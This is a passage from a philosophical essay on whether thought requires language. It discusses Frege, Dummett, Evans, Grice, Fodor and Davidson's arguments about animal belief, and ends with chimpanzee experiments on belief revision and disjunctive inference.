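Frege returned to the question shortly before his death, in an essay on the sources of mathematical knowledge written in 1924–25. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* quotes the passage. Frege writes that a thought has no necessary connection with any one sentence, because different sentences can express it. But human beings can be conscious of a thought only if they connect it with some sentence. He attributes this need to human nature, not to the nature of thoughts. He sees "no contradiction in supposing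 there to exist beings" who grasp the same thoughts without putting them into a form the senses can perceive. Leibniz had said the same about God and the angels.

Frege had explained in 1882 why humans might have this need. Sensations are vivid and constantly draw our attention, while memories are faint, so each new perception drives out whatever we had begun to recall. We can perceive a symbol even when what it stands for is absent or invisible, so it gives us a fixed point to return to. Frege compared inventing symbols to discovering how to use the wind to sail against it. He also thought that we acquire concepts by applying the same symbol to different but similar things.

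Frege anticipated the objection that if people need language to reason, they could not have invented language, because inventing it requires reason. He replied that science and technology present the same puzzle. Physicists need instruments, and engineers need physics to build them, but physics and instruments can both start out crude and improve each other. On this view, people needed some capacity for reason to start with, and a few symbols enlarged it enough for them to invent more.

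According to the encyclopedia, these arguments show at most that humans could not become aware of certain thoughts without symbols. They don't show that the thoughts would not exist. This fits Frege's later view. For Frege, thought comes before language in the sense that propositions need neither language nor thinkers, but not in the sense that humans can think without sentences. The independence of propositions doesn't settle whether a dog can think, because a proposition could exist without any dog being able to grasp it.

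Frege's claim about humans is psychological, and he gave no experimental evidence for it. He was tentative about part of it, suggesting that "perhaps" thinking begins as speech and later becomes imagined speech. If someone who had lost all language could still consciously grasp propositions, Frege would have been wrong about humans, but this wouldn't contradict anything he said about propositions.

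### Dummett's road through language

Dummett knew these passages but still claimed that Frege had made it natural for philosophers to take the "linguistic turn". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* quotes him defining this turn as the view that philosophers can explain thought by explaining language, and that they cannot explain it completely in any other way.

Dummett thought the *Foundations* showed how to make the linguistic turn. Frege asks there how we can know about numbers when we cannot perceive or imagine them, and he answers by asking what sentences containing number words mean, which turns a question about knowledge into one about language. Dummett also thought the turn was more or less inevitable once Frege had denied that thoughts are contents of the mind. If thoughts are not private ideas, and the third realm is a myth, they must exist in something else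 that everyone has access to. A shared language meets that requirement, since anyone can observe how people use its sentences.

According to Smith (1989), in *On the Origins of Analytic Philosophy*, Frege never says how someone who uses a sentence grasps its meaning, or how a particular thought becomes attached to a particular sentence. Dummett explains both through the use of language. But Smith notes that philosophers can appeal to mental acts instead, as Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, tried to do. Husserl also denied that thoughts are private ideas, so that denial does not by itself require explaining thought through language.

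Dummett's reading has serious problems as an account of what Frege believed. Dummett admitted that Frege did not explicitly make the linguistic turn and that some of Frege's remarks go against it. Brandom thinks it misleading to call Frege's subject the philosophy of language, because Frege was interested in ordinary languages only as rough ways to formulate thoughts that do not depend on them. Frege also called the act of thinking "perhaps the most mysterious of all", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him. He held that language presupposes a capacity for reason, so he could hardly have expected an account of language to remove the mystery.

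Frege also complained that "one fights against language". The sentence "Everybody loves somebody" could mean that each person loves a possibly different person, or that there is one person whom everybody loves. Frege invented a notation that expresses these two thoughts in different formulas. A defender of Dummett can reply that the notation is itself a language, so Frege was still analysing thought through language. But Frege needed some grasp of the two thoughts to see that one English or German sentence could express either, while each of his formulas expressed only one.

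The context principle therefore supports only the first part of Dummett's definition. It gives us a reason to look for the structure of what we think in sentences, but no reason to believe that we can find it only there. Dummett's view could still be right, but he would need other arguments to defend it.

### Evans starts from the other end

Gareth Evans tried the opposite order of explanation. In *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982, he first described different ways of thinking about an object, such as keeping track of something one can see or recognising a person one has met, and then used these to explain how words refer to things. Suppose the woman with the shelf says, "That bracket is loose." To understand her, a visitor who knows English still has to look and pick out the bracket she means. Evans would explain the visitor's understanding of "that bracket" partly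 by the visitor's ability to think about a thing in view.

Dummett accepted that if Evans was right, the fundamental axiom of analytical philosophy was false. He drew the odd conclusion that Evans was no longer an analytical philosopher, even though Evans worked on the same problems as the others and in much the same style.

Evans held that the parts of a thought are abilities that a thinker can exercise in many different thoughts, not ideas that the mind collects one at a time, as the old theory claimed. On his view, someone who can think that the bracket is loose must also be able to think that other things are loose, and that the bracket is in other conditions, provided they know what it is for things to be that way. His work is therefore an example of how a philosopher can put whole thoughts before their parts and also put thought before language.

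A language-first philosopher can ask whether Evans has explained enough. Keeping a bracket in view puts a person in contact with it, but a cat can keep a bird in view. To account for the thought *that* the bracket is loose, Evans must also explain what it is to apply the concept *loose* and to understand that the bracket might not be loose. Explaining this without mentioning language is much harder than describing how people follow things with their eyes.

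### Grice's photograph

Grice, whose analysis of meaning also starts from thought, wanted to explain why words mean anything at all. Cariani illustrates this kind of question with a stop sign. The sign means that drivers must stop, and it has that meaning because the traffic authority established it. Grice thought that words ultimately get their meanings from what speakers intend when they use them.

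Grice's article *Meaning* (1957) contrasts two ways of letting a man know that his wife is having an affair. I could show him a photograph of her with her lover, or I could draw a picture of the scene. The photograph would inform him even if I had left it on the table by accident, but the drawing will inform him only if he realises that I drew it to tell him something. Grice concludes that by drawing the picture I *mean* that she is having an affair, but that by showing the photograph I don't.

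Put generally, a speaker means by an utterance that something is so if the speaker intends:

1. the hearer to believe that it is so,
2. the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends this, and
3. the hearer to believe it at least partly because of recognising this intention.

None of these conditions refers to the meaning of a word. If people in a community regularly use a sound with the same sort of intention, and expect one another to do so, the sound comes to have a corresponding meaning in their language. Since a speaker means that *something is so*, the analysis starts with whole utterances and treats words as contributions to them. Grice could therefore accept the context principle and still explain language in terms of thought.

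The philosopher John Searle objected to Grice with a story in which Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to think he is a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line of poetry, "Knowest thou the land where the lemon trees bloom?" He recites it, hoping that they will recognise what he wants them to believe and believe it for that reason. He may satisfy all three of Grice's conditions, but the line does not mean "I am a German officer". Defenders of Grice reply that what a speaker means on one occasion can differ from what the sentence means, and that only the regular practice of German speakers gives the line its meaning. They then have to explain how practice fixes the meaning of sentences that nobody has ever used, and for that they need the meanings of words, and therefore compositionality.

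The standard reply is that someone who intends to tell a friend that the landlord will repair the shelf by Friday unless the tenants complain must already be able to think it. If people can think such a thing only because they have a language, the intention cannot explain how language came to have meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Frege makes a similar point. It grants that, on Grice's conception, a speaker must be able to represent what they want to convey. But if people need language to represent it, the speaker needs language before forming the intention.

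This reply leaves Grice's three conditions intact as a description of communication, but it shows that they are only half of a thought-first theory. The other half has to explain how beliefs and intentions get their content without appealing to the meanings of public words. Fodor thought mentalese could do this.

### Fodor's first word

Fodor's best-known argument for mentalese in *The Language of Thought* starts from how a child could learn a first word. Suppose that the child hears people say "dog" and has to work out what it means. Fodor argued as follows:

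1. To learn what a word means, a child must form a guess about when the word applies, such as "'Dog' applies to a thing if and only if it is a dog", and test it against what people say.
2. To form this guess, the child must already be able to represent something as a dog.
3. A child who is learning a first word has no public language in which to do so.
4. So the child must have an inner medium of representation that is not a public language.

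The child cannot have learned the inner medium in the same way, because that would have required another medium in which to guess at the meanings of the first one's symbols, and so on without end. Preston reports that Fodor concluded that no thinker could have learned the language of thought. Fodor compared it to a computer's machine code. Programmers can write in other languages because the computer can translate them into machine code, but it runs machine code without translation because its makers built it to do so.

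Ludwig Wittgenstein criticised Saint Augustine for describing the infant as if it already had a language, like a traveller in a foreign country who doesn't speak the local one, but Fodor replied that Augustine was right.

The argument implies that a child can learn a word only if they already have a symbol for it or can build one from other symbols. Attempts to build most everyday concepts from simpler ones have failed, because few words have exact definitions. Fodor was therefore willing to say that we are born with a vast stock of concepts, perhaps including *carburettor*, and that experience only triggers them. Many philosophers find this absurd, and his critics take it as a sign that one of the premises is false.

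They usually reject the first premise. They say learning a word can be more like learning to ride a bicycle than like testing a theory. A child says "dog" in front of a dog and people smile, or says it in front of a cat and they correct her. Eventually she uses the word as others do, without ever having guessed at its meaning. Frege's 1882 account fits this reply, because he thought people first acquire a concept by applying the same symbol to similar things, whereas Fodor thought they must have the concept before they can learn the symbol. Language models also learn to use words without first stating a hypothesis, through many small changes to their weights, but this doesn't settle whether they learn what the words mean.

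Fodor could object that training works only on a child who already responds to the right similarities, since she has to extend "dog" to other dogs and not to everything with fur or on a lead. This is true, and it shows that she needs some inborn ability to sort things. But pigeons can learn to sort pictures, and a pigeon that pecks at pictures of trees does not obviously have the thought that something is a tree. To get from the ability to sort things to an inner language, Fodor has to assume that the child sorts them by forming and testing propositions, which his critics deny.

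## Why did Davidson hold that only an interpreter of speech can think?

Davidson agreed with Fodor's critics that a creature can sort things without thinking about them. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he pointed out that if sorting were enough for having a concept, an earthworm would have the concepts of dry and moist, and a tomato plant those of day and night. On his account, a creature has a concept only if it can judge that something falls under the concept and knows that the judgement might be wrong. He concluded that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can do this.

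On Davidson's view, thinkers need not share a language. If one of the last two people on earth spoke only Sherpa and the other only English, they could still learn to understand each other. In *Thought and talk*, he also rejected the claim that believing snow is white is just being disposed to say something that means snow is white. This claim would have given him a quick argument for his conclusion, but he thought nobody has to accept it, since a creature without language might be in the same state of mind.

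### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's arguments grew out of his work on *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what a speaker means and believes from the speaker's behaviour and surroundings alone. Suppose a traveller stands beside a stranger whose language she doesn't know. It starts to rain, and the stranger looks up and says, "Tessa vor." The traveller can tell that he takes this sentence to be true, but she doesn't know what it means or what he believes.

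If the speaker believes that it is raining, the sentence he accepts probably means that it is raining. But it could mean that it is snowing, if he mistakenly believes that it is snowing, or that the gods are angry, if he believes that whenever it rains. Each combination of meaning and belief explains why he accepts the sentence. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Davidson's description of this acceptance as a "vector of two forces". The traveller can observe that he accepts the sentence, but she has to work out what it means and what he believes at the same time.

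Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which his teacher W. V. Quine had introduced as a maxim for translators. Ludwig divides it into two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, and that his beliefs, desires and actions mostly fit together in a rational way. So the traveller supposes that the stranger isn't wrong about the rain falling on his head. This holds his belief fixed while she works on the meaning, and she guesses:

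"Tessa vor", said by a person x at a time t, is true if and only if it is raining near x at t.

She then tests the guess. If he also accepts the sentence under dry thunderclouds, it may be about storms. She can find his logical words by looking for patterns. If he accepts "Tessa vor ko luma bis" exactly when he accepts both "Tessa vor" and "luma bis", "ko" probably means "and".

One day somebody empties a bucket from the roof. The stranger, who is indoors, sees water run down the window and says, "Tessa vor." The traveller could change her theory so that the sentence is about any falling water. But if everything else he has said fits the theory that it is about rain, it makes more sense to suppose he is mistaken. An interpreter therefore needs the idea that someone can take a sentence to be true when it is false, and much of Davidson's case depends on this.

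Davidson regarded charity as a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness, because he thought nobody could be wrong about nearly everything. He considered the claim that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. We think of the earth as a large, cold, solid body that circles a star. If the ancients believed none of this, Davidson asked, is it clear that they were thinking about the earth? A false belief has to be about something, and a person needs many true beliefs to determine what it is about.

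Ludwig doubts that this justifies charity towards every possible speaker. People could use language to communicate even if they could interpret only those with roughly the same beliefs. In practice the traveller also knows that the stranger is human, with a body and surroundings like hers, which helps her guess what he is thinking. Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that neither linguists nor children learn languages in the way Davidson described. Davidson replied that he had never said they did. He wanted to know what makes thought and speech intelligible to others, however people actually learn to understand them.

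### One belief needs many others

Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher, told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson tried to make this less obvious. To believe that the cat went up a tree, the dog would need the concept of a tree. It would therefore have to believe many other things about trees, for instance that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single belief on the list is compulsory, but a creature with none of them would not be thinking about a tree. This is *holism* about belief, the view that a belief has its content only through its connections with other beliefs. Davidson's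 argument from holism runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many related beliefs.
2. A creature can have many related beliefs only if there is a complex pattern in what it does and would do.
3. Only creatures with language have a pattern of behaviour that is complex enough.
4. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Critics of holism worry that if every belief depends on all the others, no two people can share a belief, because no two people agree about everything. Davidson held that two people share a thought if their states of mind are similar enough for each to interpret the other. Some connections between beliefs also matter more than others. Learning that it is raining today hardly affects what someone means by "rain", but learning that rain comes from condensing water vapour affects it a good deal.

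This makes the first premise easier to accept, but it leaves open how many beliefs a creature needs, and of what kind. A dog might believe that trees stay where they are, that cats climb them and that dogs can't, but have no opinion about whether trees burn. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that we can often correctly say that an animal acts for reasons, even if it has those reasons only in certain contexts. The dog may reason quite well about cats in trees but be unable to use the same concepts elsewhere.

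Davidson replied to such suggestions that the important question is whether animals have concepts at all, not whether theirs are simpler than ours. He held that a thinker needs something like the logical words "some" and "all". If a language had only a fixed stock of names and predicates, joined by words such as "and" and "not", we could list the conditions under which each simple sentence is true without ever saying what the names stand for. So nothing about its speakers would force us to credit them with the idea of an object. In his view, a creature without that idea lacks even the rudiments of thought.

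Setting a higher standard for thought makes it more plausible that only speakers meet it, but less plausible that every thinker has to. For example, it isn't clear why a belief about one cat and one tree should require a grasp of "all". Davidson himself wrote that holism suggests only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

### The oldest tree in sight

Davidson adds to Malcolm's story that the oak is the oldest tree in view. Does the dog believe that the cat climbed the oldest tree in view, or that it climbed the same tree as last time? For a person, these are different beliefs. Someone who thinks the maple is older can believe that the cat went up the oak and deny that it went up the oldest tree, and we can find this out by asking her. Davidson thought we have no idea how to decide which belief the dog has, or even what the question means. Similarly, a dog seems to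 know that its master is home. If its master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home?

Actions alone don't settle this kind of question, even for people. A man who takes an apple instead of a pear may prefer apples, red things or whatever is on his left. Repeated tests can make some of these explanations more likely than others, but without words it is still hard to tell when he regards two options as the same.

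We could avoid the problem by saying only that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it, which leaves open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answered that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and he could not see what way that would be.

Ludwig has a better reply. We can say that it is 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the choice is arbitrary, but the air still has a temperature. Likewise, several English sentences may describe the dog's belief equally well, though each makes the dog sound more sophisticated than it is. We can tell from the whole group of sentences how finely the dog distinguishes things. We can also rule out many beliefs, such as that the cat has vanished or turned into an acorn, because they don't fit the dog's barking. Davidson had used the same analogy to explain why a speaker's words can have more than one correct interpretation.

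A defender of Davidson could say that the analogy fails. We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit without losing anything, but replacing "the oak" with "the oldest tree in sight" gives a different belief, since only someone with the second belief should change her mind on hearing that the maple is older. If we remove from the dog's belief every consequence that the dog couldn't draw, perhaps nothing that could be true or false will remain.

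That depends on what the dog can work out. Ludwig mentions an old tale about the hunting dog of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The dog comes to a place where its quarry could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at two, finds no scent, and sets off down the third without sniffing. If a dog did this because it had ruled out the alternatives, its thinking would have some logical structure, whatever words we used for the roads.

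Davidson conceded in *Thought and talk* that his examples of dogs and their masters did not amount to an argument. At best, he wrote, they show that without speech we lack the evidence for the fine distinctions we are used to making. He thought more could be said against thought without language, and tried a different approach.

### Surprise

The main argument of *Rational Animals* does not depend on how finely we can describe a dog's beliefs:

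1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. So a creature has propositional attitudes only if it has a language.

Davidson put the word "argument" in quotation marks and said his reasoning could be challenged at several points. The first premise is the hardest to challenge, since a person must believe some things about guns even to wonder whether one is loaded.

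The second premise is much harder to accept, because people mostly think about the world and not about their own beliefs. Davidson agreed that they do, but argued that being surprised requires a belief about a belief. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud noise could startle him even if he had no beliefs. But to be *surprised* that the coin is missing, he has to notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now finds, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. Davidson claimed that nobody could have the many beliefs that any one belief requires without being open to this kind of surprise.

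Donald Weiss had imagined a creature that seems to be surprised without having a language. Arthur, a superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth, where people watch him through one-way mirrors. He finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it out, but it stays hard. He paces, then sits and stares for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

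Davidson complained that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements begged the question, but he accepted that if Arthur was surprised, he had thoughts about his own beliefs. A sceptic could say merely that one fire failed and Arthur made a hotter one, but would still have to explain the fifteen minutes.

The argument from surprise has a gap even when applied to people. When the man finds his pocket empty, he may simply stop believing that the coin is there and look in his other pocket. He needs only thoughts about coins and pockets to do this. Davidson noticed the difference between changing one's mind and being surprised, but did not show that every creature that can change its mind must also be capable of surprise.

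His best reply is that without the idea of error, the creature has only changed its response. An earthworm that eats poison harms itself, but it hasn't mistaken the poison for food. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, gives the example of the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and spread its pollen. A man who did the same with a plant shaped like a woman might have believed it was a woman, but the wasp has no belief. The example is persuasive partly because we assume that the wasp learns nothing from the encounter. The reply is less persuasive for a dog that gives up on the oak and sniffs around the maple.

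Ludwig raises two further problems. First, some psychologists have argued that young children who can already talk go through a stage when they cannot recognise that they once held a false belief. If so, these children have beliefs but cannot be surprised in Davidson's sense. Second, a being that knew everything would surely have beliefs but would never be surprised. Davidson could reply that such a being would still understand what it would mean to be wrong, but then he could not use surprise to show that believers must understand this.

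Ludwig nevertheless accepts the second premise, for a different reason. He assumes that anything with beliefs is an agent, and an agent must have beliefs about which of its actions will get it what it wants. It therefore needs the concept of an action, which involves the concepts of belief and desire. But this argument also has a gap, because a rat might believe that pressing a lever brings food without classifying the pressing as something done because of a belief and a desire.

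### Two senses of "the concept of belief"

The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that Davidson's argument seems plausible because it shifts between meanings of "the concept of belief". In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that people have states of mind that represent the world and may misrepresent it. A creature plausibly needs language to understand this, as the third premise requires. But the second premise then becomes doubtful, because a small child seems able to believe that there is milk in the cup without this understanding.

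In a weaker sense, having the concept may only mean having some understanding of the difference between how one takes things to be and how they are. It is more plausible that every believer has this understanding. But the third premise then becomes doubtful, because a creature without language might show it by checking, searching and correcting itself. If the argument uses the weak sense in one premise and the demanding sense in the other, its conclusion doesn't follow.

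In *The Problem of Objectivity*, an essay in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson treats having a concept, making a judgement and having the concept of truth as equivalent, so a creature that has one has all three. He allows that a thinker may grasp the concept of truth without being able to articulate it, so a child can have it without a theory of the mind. But he denies that adjusting to failure is enough to show a grasp of this concept, since animals can learn complicated routines without learning *that* anything is so.

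This removes the ambiguity, but Davidson says that he is "reserving" the word "concept" for creatures that can recognise their own mistakes, and if belief requires concepts in this sense, the second premise is true almost by definition. Someone who uses "belief" for whatever explains the dog's barking can agree that dogs have no beliefs in Davidson's sense and still ask what they have instead. To support the third premise, Davidson then has to show that a creature without language could never recognise a mistake.

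### Two people and a lion

Understanding speech requires the idea of a mistake. To understand a stranger's remark about rain, a traveller must think about the same rain and allow that one of them may be wrong. So language is enough for having the concept of objective truth. But Davidson also needed to show that language is the only way to get that concept, and of this step he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea what another way could be, and offered an analogy instead of a proof.

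A surveyor who cannot move from her spot can see which direction a tower lies in, but not how far away it is. If she can walk along a baseline of length b, and measure the angles α and β between the baseline and the tower from its two ends, she can calculate the tower's distance d from the baseline:

d = b · sin α · sin β / sin(α + β)

Davidson compared a solitary creature to a surveyor who cannot move, and so cannot find the distance to a tower by measuring angles from both ends of a baseline. The creature can respond successfully to things, but the question of whether it has got them right has no content for it. A second creature provides another position, and language is the baseline between the two. Davidson used *triangulation* to mean two creatures responding to a common object and to each other's responses to it.

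*What Thought Requires* (2001), another essay in the collection, describes a case in which two people see a lion and each hides behind a tree. Each sees the other hide, so in future one of them may hide just because the other does. One day, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as he normally responds to a gazelle. The other can see both the lion and the inappropriate response. Davidson claimed only that this is the kind of situation in which the idea of a mistake could arise, not that it is enough to give either of them that idea.

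He contrasted this with an octopus trained to pick out the letter W. If it goes to a V instead, the trainers call this a mistake because the choice doesn't match their own way of sorting the letters, but nothing shows that the octopus was trying to sort them that way.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, objects that one person can provide both points of view at different times. I might see what looks like a man on a hillside, then get closer two minutes later and see only a small, withered tree. I know that men do not turn into trees and that a tree like this doesn't take root in minutes. To make my beliefs consistent, I have to give one of them up, and the obvious one is my belief that I saw a man. This gives me a use for the idea of a false belief without involving anyone else.

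Davidson could reply that this walker already has beliefs about men and trees and sees that they conflict, and that we still need to explain how a creature could get that far. Before it has any idea of truth, it only responds one way at a distance and another way close up, and nothing makes the second response a correction of the first. But the same difficulty arises for the two people and the lion. One of them hides and the other doesn't, and nothing in this makes one response right and the other wrong unless one of them already has some idea of getting things right. Davidson admits that triangulation is not sufficient for that idea. If he can't explain how two creatures get from different responses to the idea of a mistake, then he can't conclude that two are needed just because it is equally hard to explain how one creature could do it.

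Even if a second creature is necessary, it may not have to speak. We see the dog barking up the wrong tree and recognise its mistake without any help from the dog. Perhaps one wordless animal could do the same with another. Davidson would say that neither animal has thoughts, so neither can make a mistake or recognise one. But as Ludwig points out, Davidson is trying to prove that conclusion, so he can't use it as a premise.

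Ludwig also thinks that even if the argument worked, it would show less than Davidson wanted. To have a concept is to be able to apply it when the occasion arises. So the argument would show at most that a thinker must be able to communicate, not that it has ever done so.

### Which cause is the thought about?

Davidson later used triangulation to solve a second problem. A dog that is fed after hearing a bell will in time salivate at the sound. But why say that the dog is responding to the bell, when it would salivate in just the same way if something else made the air near its ears vibrate or stimulated the same nerves? A thought about a cow raises the same problem. The chain of causes leading to it includes the cow, the light from the cow and the activity of the eye, so what makes it a thought about the cow and not about the light?

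Tyler Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. Davidson objected that when a child sees a cow, the light entering her eyes and the signals in her nerves are just as normal a cause of her belief as the cow is. But if her teacher is looking at the cow too, the two of them share neither the light nor the nerve signals, and the nearest common cause of their responses is the cow. Davidson concluded that it takes two points of view to locate what a thought is about.

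According to Ludwig, adding a second person doesn't narrow the causes down to one. Suppose two people are watching the news and exclaim at the same moment. The screen, the signal that reaches the set, the studio cameras and the event they recorded are all common causes of the exclamations. Similarly, the cow is a common cause of what the child and the teacher say, but so is whatever produced the cow.

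Davidson's rule of taking the *nearest* shared cause deals with some of this. It picks out the cow and not the cow's parents. When people watch television, it picks out the screen, although they may be thinking about an earthquake a thousand miles away. But the rule applies only to the simplest perceptual beliefs, and Davidson said that even these need a network of other concepts. Ludwig also asks what makes two responses the same, since the child's cry of "Cow!" resembles the teacher's in some ways and differs in others. Davidson answers that creatures who are enough alike naturally find the same things similar, including each other's responses.

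On this account, a thought gets its object from a history of shared responses. Two dogs that chase the same cat and watch each other do it have such a history, but Davidson thought that their interactions are too simple to give either of them a thought, and that only communication is complex enough. That is the third premise of the argument from holism again, so this use of triangulation gives no independent reason to think that thought requires language.

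### Behaviour before speech

Before the traveller can interpret "Tessa vor", she has to know that the stranger is telling her something. He could be singing, cursing or practising a speech. To rule these out, she has to make some sense of what he wants and what he is doing before she understands a word. Davidson himself writes in *Thought and talk* that an interpreter cannot tell when a speaker takes a sentence to be true without attributing desires to him and describing his actions as intentional.

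This seems to undermine his position. If we have to interpret people's behaviour before we can interpret their speech, then we can interpret behaviour without speech, and it is unclear why we couldn't do the same with a creature that never speaks.

Davidson could answer that the traveller's first guesses are provisional. She assumes that the stranger wants to tell her something, which helps her interpret his words. From his words she then learns more exactly what he wanted, and sometimes that she was wrong. Davidson held that an interpreter has to settle meanings, beliefs and desires together, because the evidence for each depends on the other two. On this view, a guess about the dog never gets the support that a first guess about the stranger gets from everything he goes on to say.

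This is a good reason to treat guesses about the dog with more caution, but its later behaviour can confirm or correct them. If the dog leaves when the cat jumps down from the maple, we have learned something about what the dog was after.

Davidson admitted that we explain and sometimes predict what animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we often have no better way. But he denied that this proves animals have beliefs or desires. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy a plane and believed it could hit the plane by turning left. The explanation would be reasonable, given what the observer knew, but false. The missile moves as it does because people with those beliefs and desires designed it.

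The missile shows that an explanation in terms of beliefs can work when there are none. But Davidson himself noted that many animals are much more like us than missiles are in the range of things they do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour. Both differences matter in deciding whether to take the explanation literally. Davidson answered that our explanations of animals are richer than the behaviour requires. That may be a reason to look for a more modest description of what the dog thinks, rather than to conclude that it doesn't think.

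### Thoughts that nobody could confirm

A critic might accept everything Davidson says about evidence but reply that it concerns only what we can find out. The dog may have a definite belief about the oak even if we can't tell what it is. On this view, Davidson has shown only that nobody can confirm a wordless thought, which leaves open whether any exist.

Davidson assumed that under favourable conditions an observer can tell what someone thinks, but he insisted that this is not verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if evidence could establish it. He didn't think that anyone could define beliefs in terms of behaviour, or that observation is the only way to know about them, since people usually know their own beliefs without observing anything.

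In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson replied that it was his opponents who begged the question. They claim that a creature could have a thought even if nothing it did or could ever do would distinguish it from a creature with no thoughts. He argued that this claim assumes one can have a thought without being able, even in principle, to show any grasp of it. Davidson, like interpretationists generally, held that what a creature believes cannot be entirely hidden from an interpreter who knows everything it does and would do.

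The reply works against thoughts that could make no difference to behaviour, but the supposed belief of Malcolm's dog affects where it runs, where it barks and where it looks next. An interpreter who knew everything the dog would do might still be unable to choose between "the oak" and "the oldest tree in sight", but could rule out many other beliefs. If beliefs are what such an interpreter would attribute, the natural conclusion is that the dog has a belief with less exact content than ours. To conclude that the dog has no belief, Davidson needs the further claim, which he admitted he could not prove, that a believer must have the idea of a mistake and can get it only from language.

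## Do animals, infants and people raised without a language have beliefs?

A dog that leaves the oak and sniffs around the maple may have realised that it was wrong about the cat, or it may just have lost interest in the oak. We can't tell which by watching it, so psychologists have designed experiments in which a creature that only follows habits should act differently from one that has beliefs.

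Some of these experiments test whether an animal can recognize that it was wrong. Davidson held that a creature can get the idea of a mistake only from language. If an animal gave up a choice because it learned that its grounds were bad, and not just because it failed to get food, that would be evidence against him. Other experiments test for inferences that depend on the form of a thought. Someone who knows that her keys are in the drawer or in her coat, and finds that they aren't in the drawer, can conclude that they are in her coat. The same reasoning works for cups, boxes and roads, so a creature that can do it with all of them probably has thoughts containing something like "or" and "not". Psychologists also test whether a creature expects others to act on false beliefs. If it does, it has some version of the concept of belief. Davidson thought that every believer must have this concept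 and that only speakers could have it.

### The stone in the box

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, reported that chimpanzees change their minds about where food is when the new evidence is stronger than the old, and otherwise stick to their first choice. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, describes two experiments with 15 chimpanzees. In each, an experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave the animal evidence for one of them. After it chose, the experimenter gave it evidence for the other place and let it choose again. The chimpanzees switched much more often when the first evidence was weaker than the second.

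This doesn't show that the chimpanzees thought about the evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out that an amoeba also acts rationally, in a sense, when it follows chemical signals towards food. A chimpanzee might likewise go wherever the signs of food are strongest.

Another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, was harder to pass in this way. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In another version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. The stone and the picture took away the animal's reason for its choice without giving it direct evidence for the alternative. The chimpanzees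 switched more often after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about the same in both versions.

Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it is very hard to explain this behaviour without supposing that the animals reflect. But a chimpanzee may have thought only that an apple was making the noise, and then that a stone was. In that case it had thoughts about apples and stones but not about its own beliefs, just as a man who finds his pocket empty may think only about the missing coin. This explanation helps Davidson only if thoughts about apples and stones don't count as beliefs.

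Apes also look again when the evidence is evenly balanced. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when apes received new evidence that was as strong as the old but pointed to a different place, they checked for themselves before choosing. They looked first where they had previously believed the food to be. This suggests that they were considering both pieces of evidence, contrary to some psychologists' suspicion that animals consider only one at a time, because an ape thinking only of the new evidence would have had no reason to start there.

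The conference abstract also describes a test that resembles Davidson's triangulation. A chimpanzee chose a location, and then a competitor chose the other one. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, but not what the evidence was. Chimpanzees gave up their own choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. The result barely passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.043), so the experiment needs repeating. If the result replicates, chimpanzees can use another's response to correct their own without language, although Davidson would deny that this means they understand what a mistake is.

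### The other cup

Psychologists use cups to test for the inference that Chrysippus's dog was supposed to have made at the crossroads. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which had food under it, and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to take the smaller reward if they hadn't seen where the food went. A second experiment found the same effect when the chimpanzees never saw the food being hidden and the number of hiding places varied. The chimpanzees seem to treat a guess differently from something they have seen. In two further experiments, they received information about what was under the cup they had not chosen, and adjusted their choices accordingly. Jones and Call conclude that a creature doesn't need language to reason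 "A or B; not A; so B", which logicians call the *disjunctive syllogism*.

Success with two cups has simpler explanations. The animal may avoid a cup it knows to be empty and take the other one, without concluding that the food must be there. Or it may think "maybe here" about each cup separately and drop one of the two thoughts, without ever linking the cups by "or".

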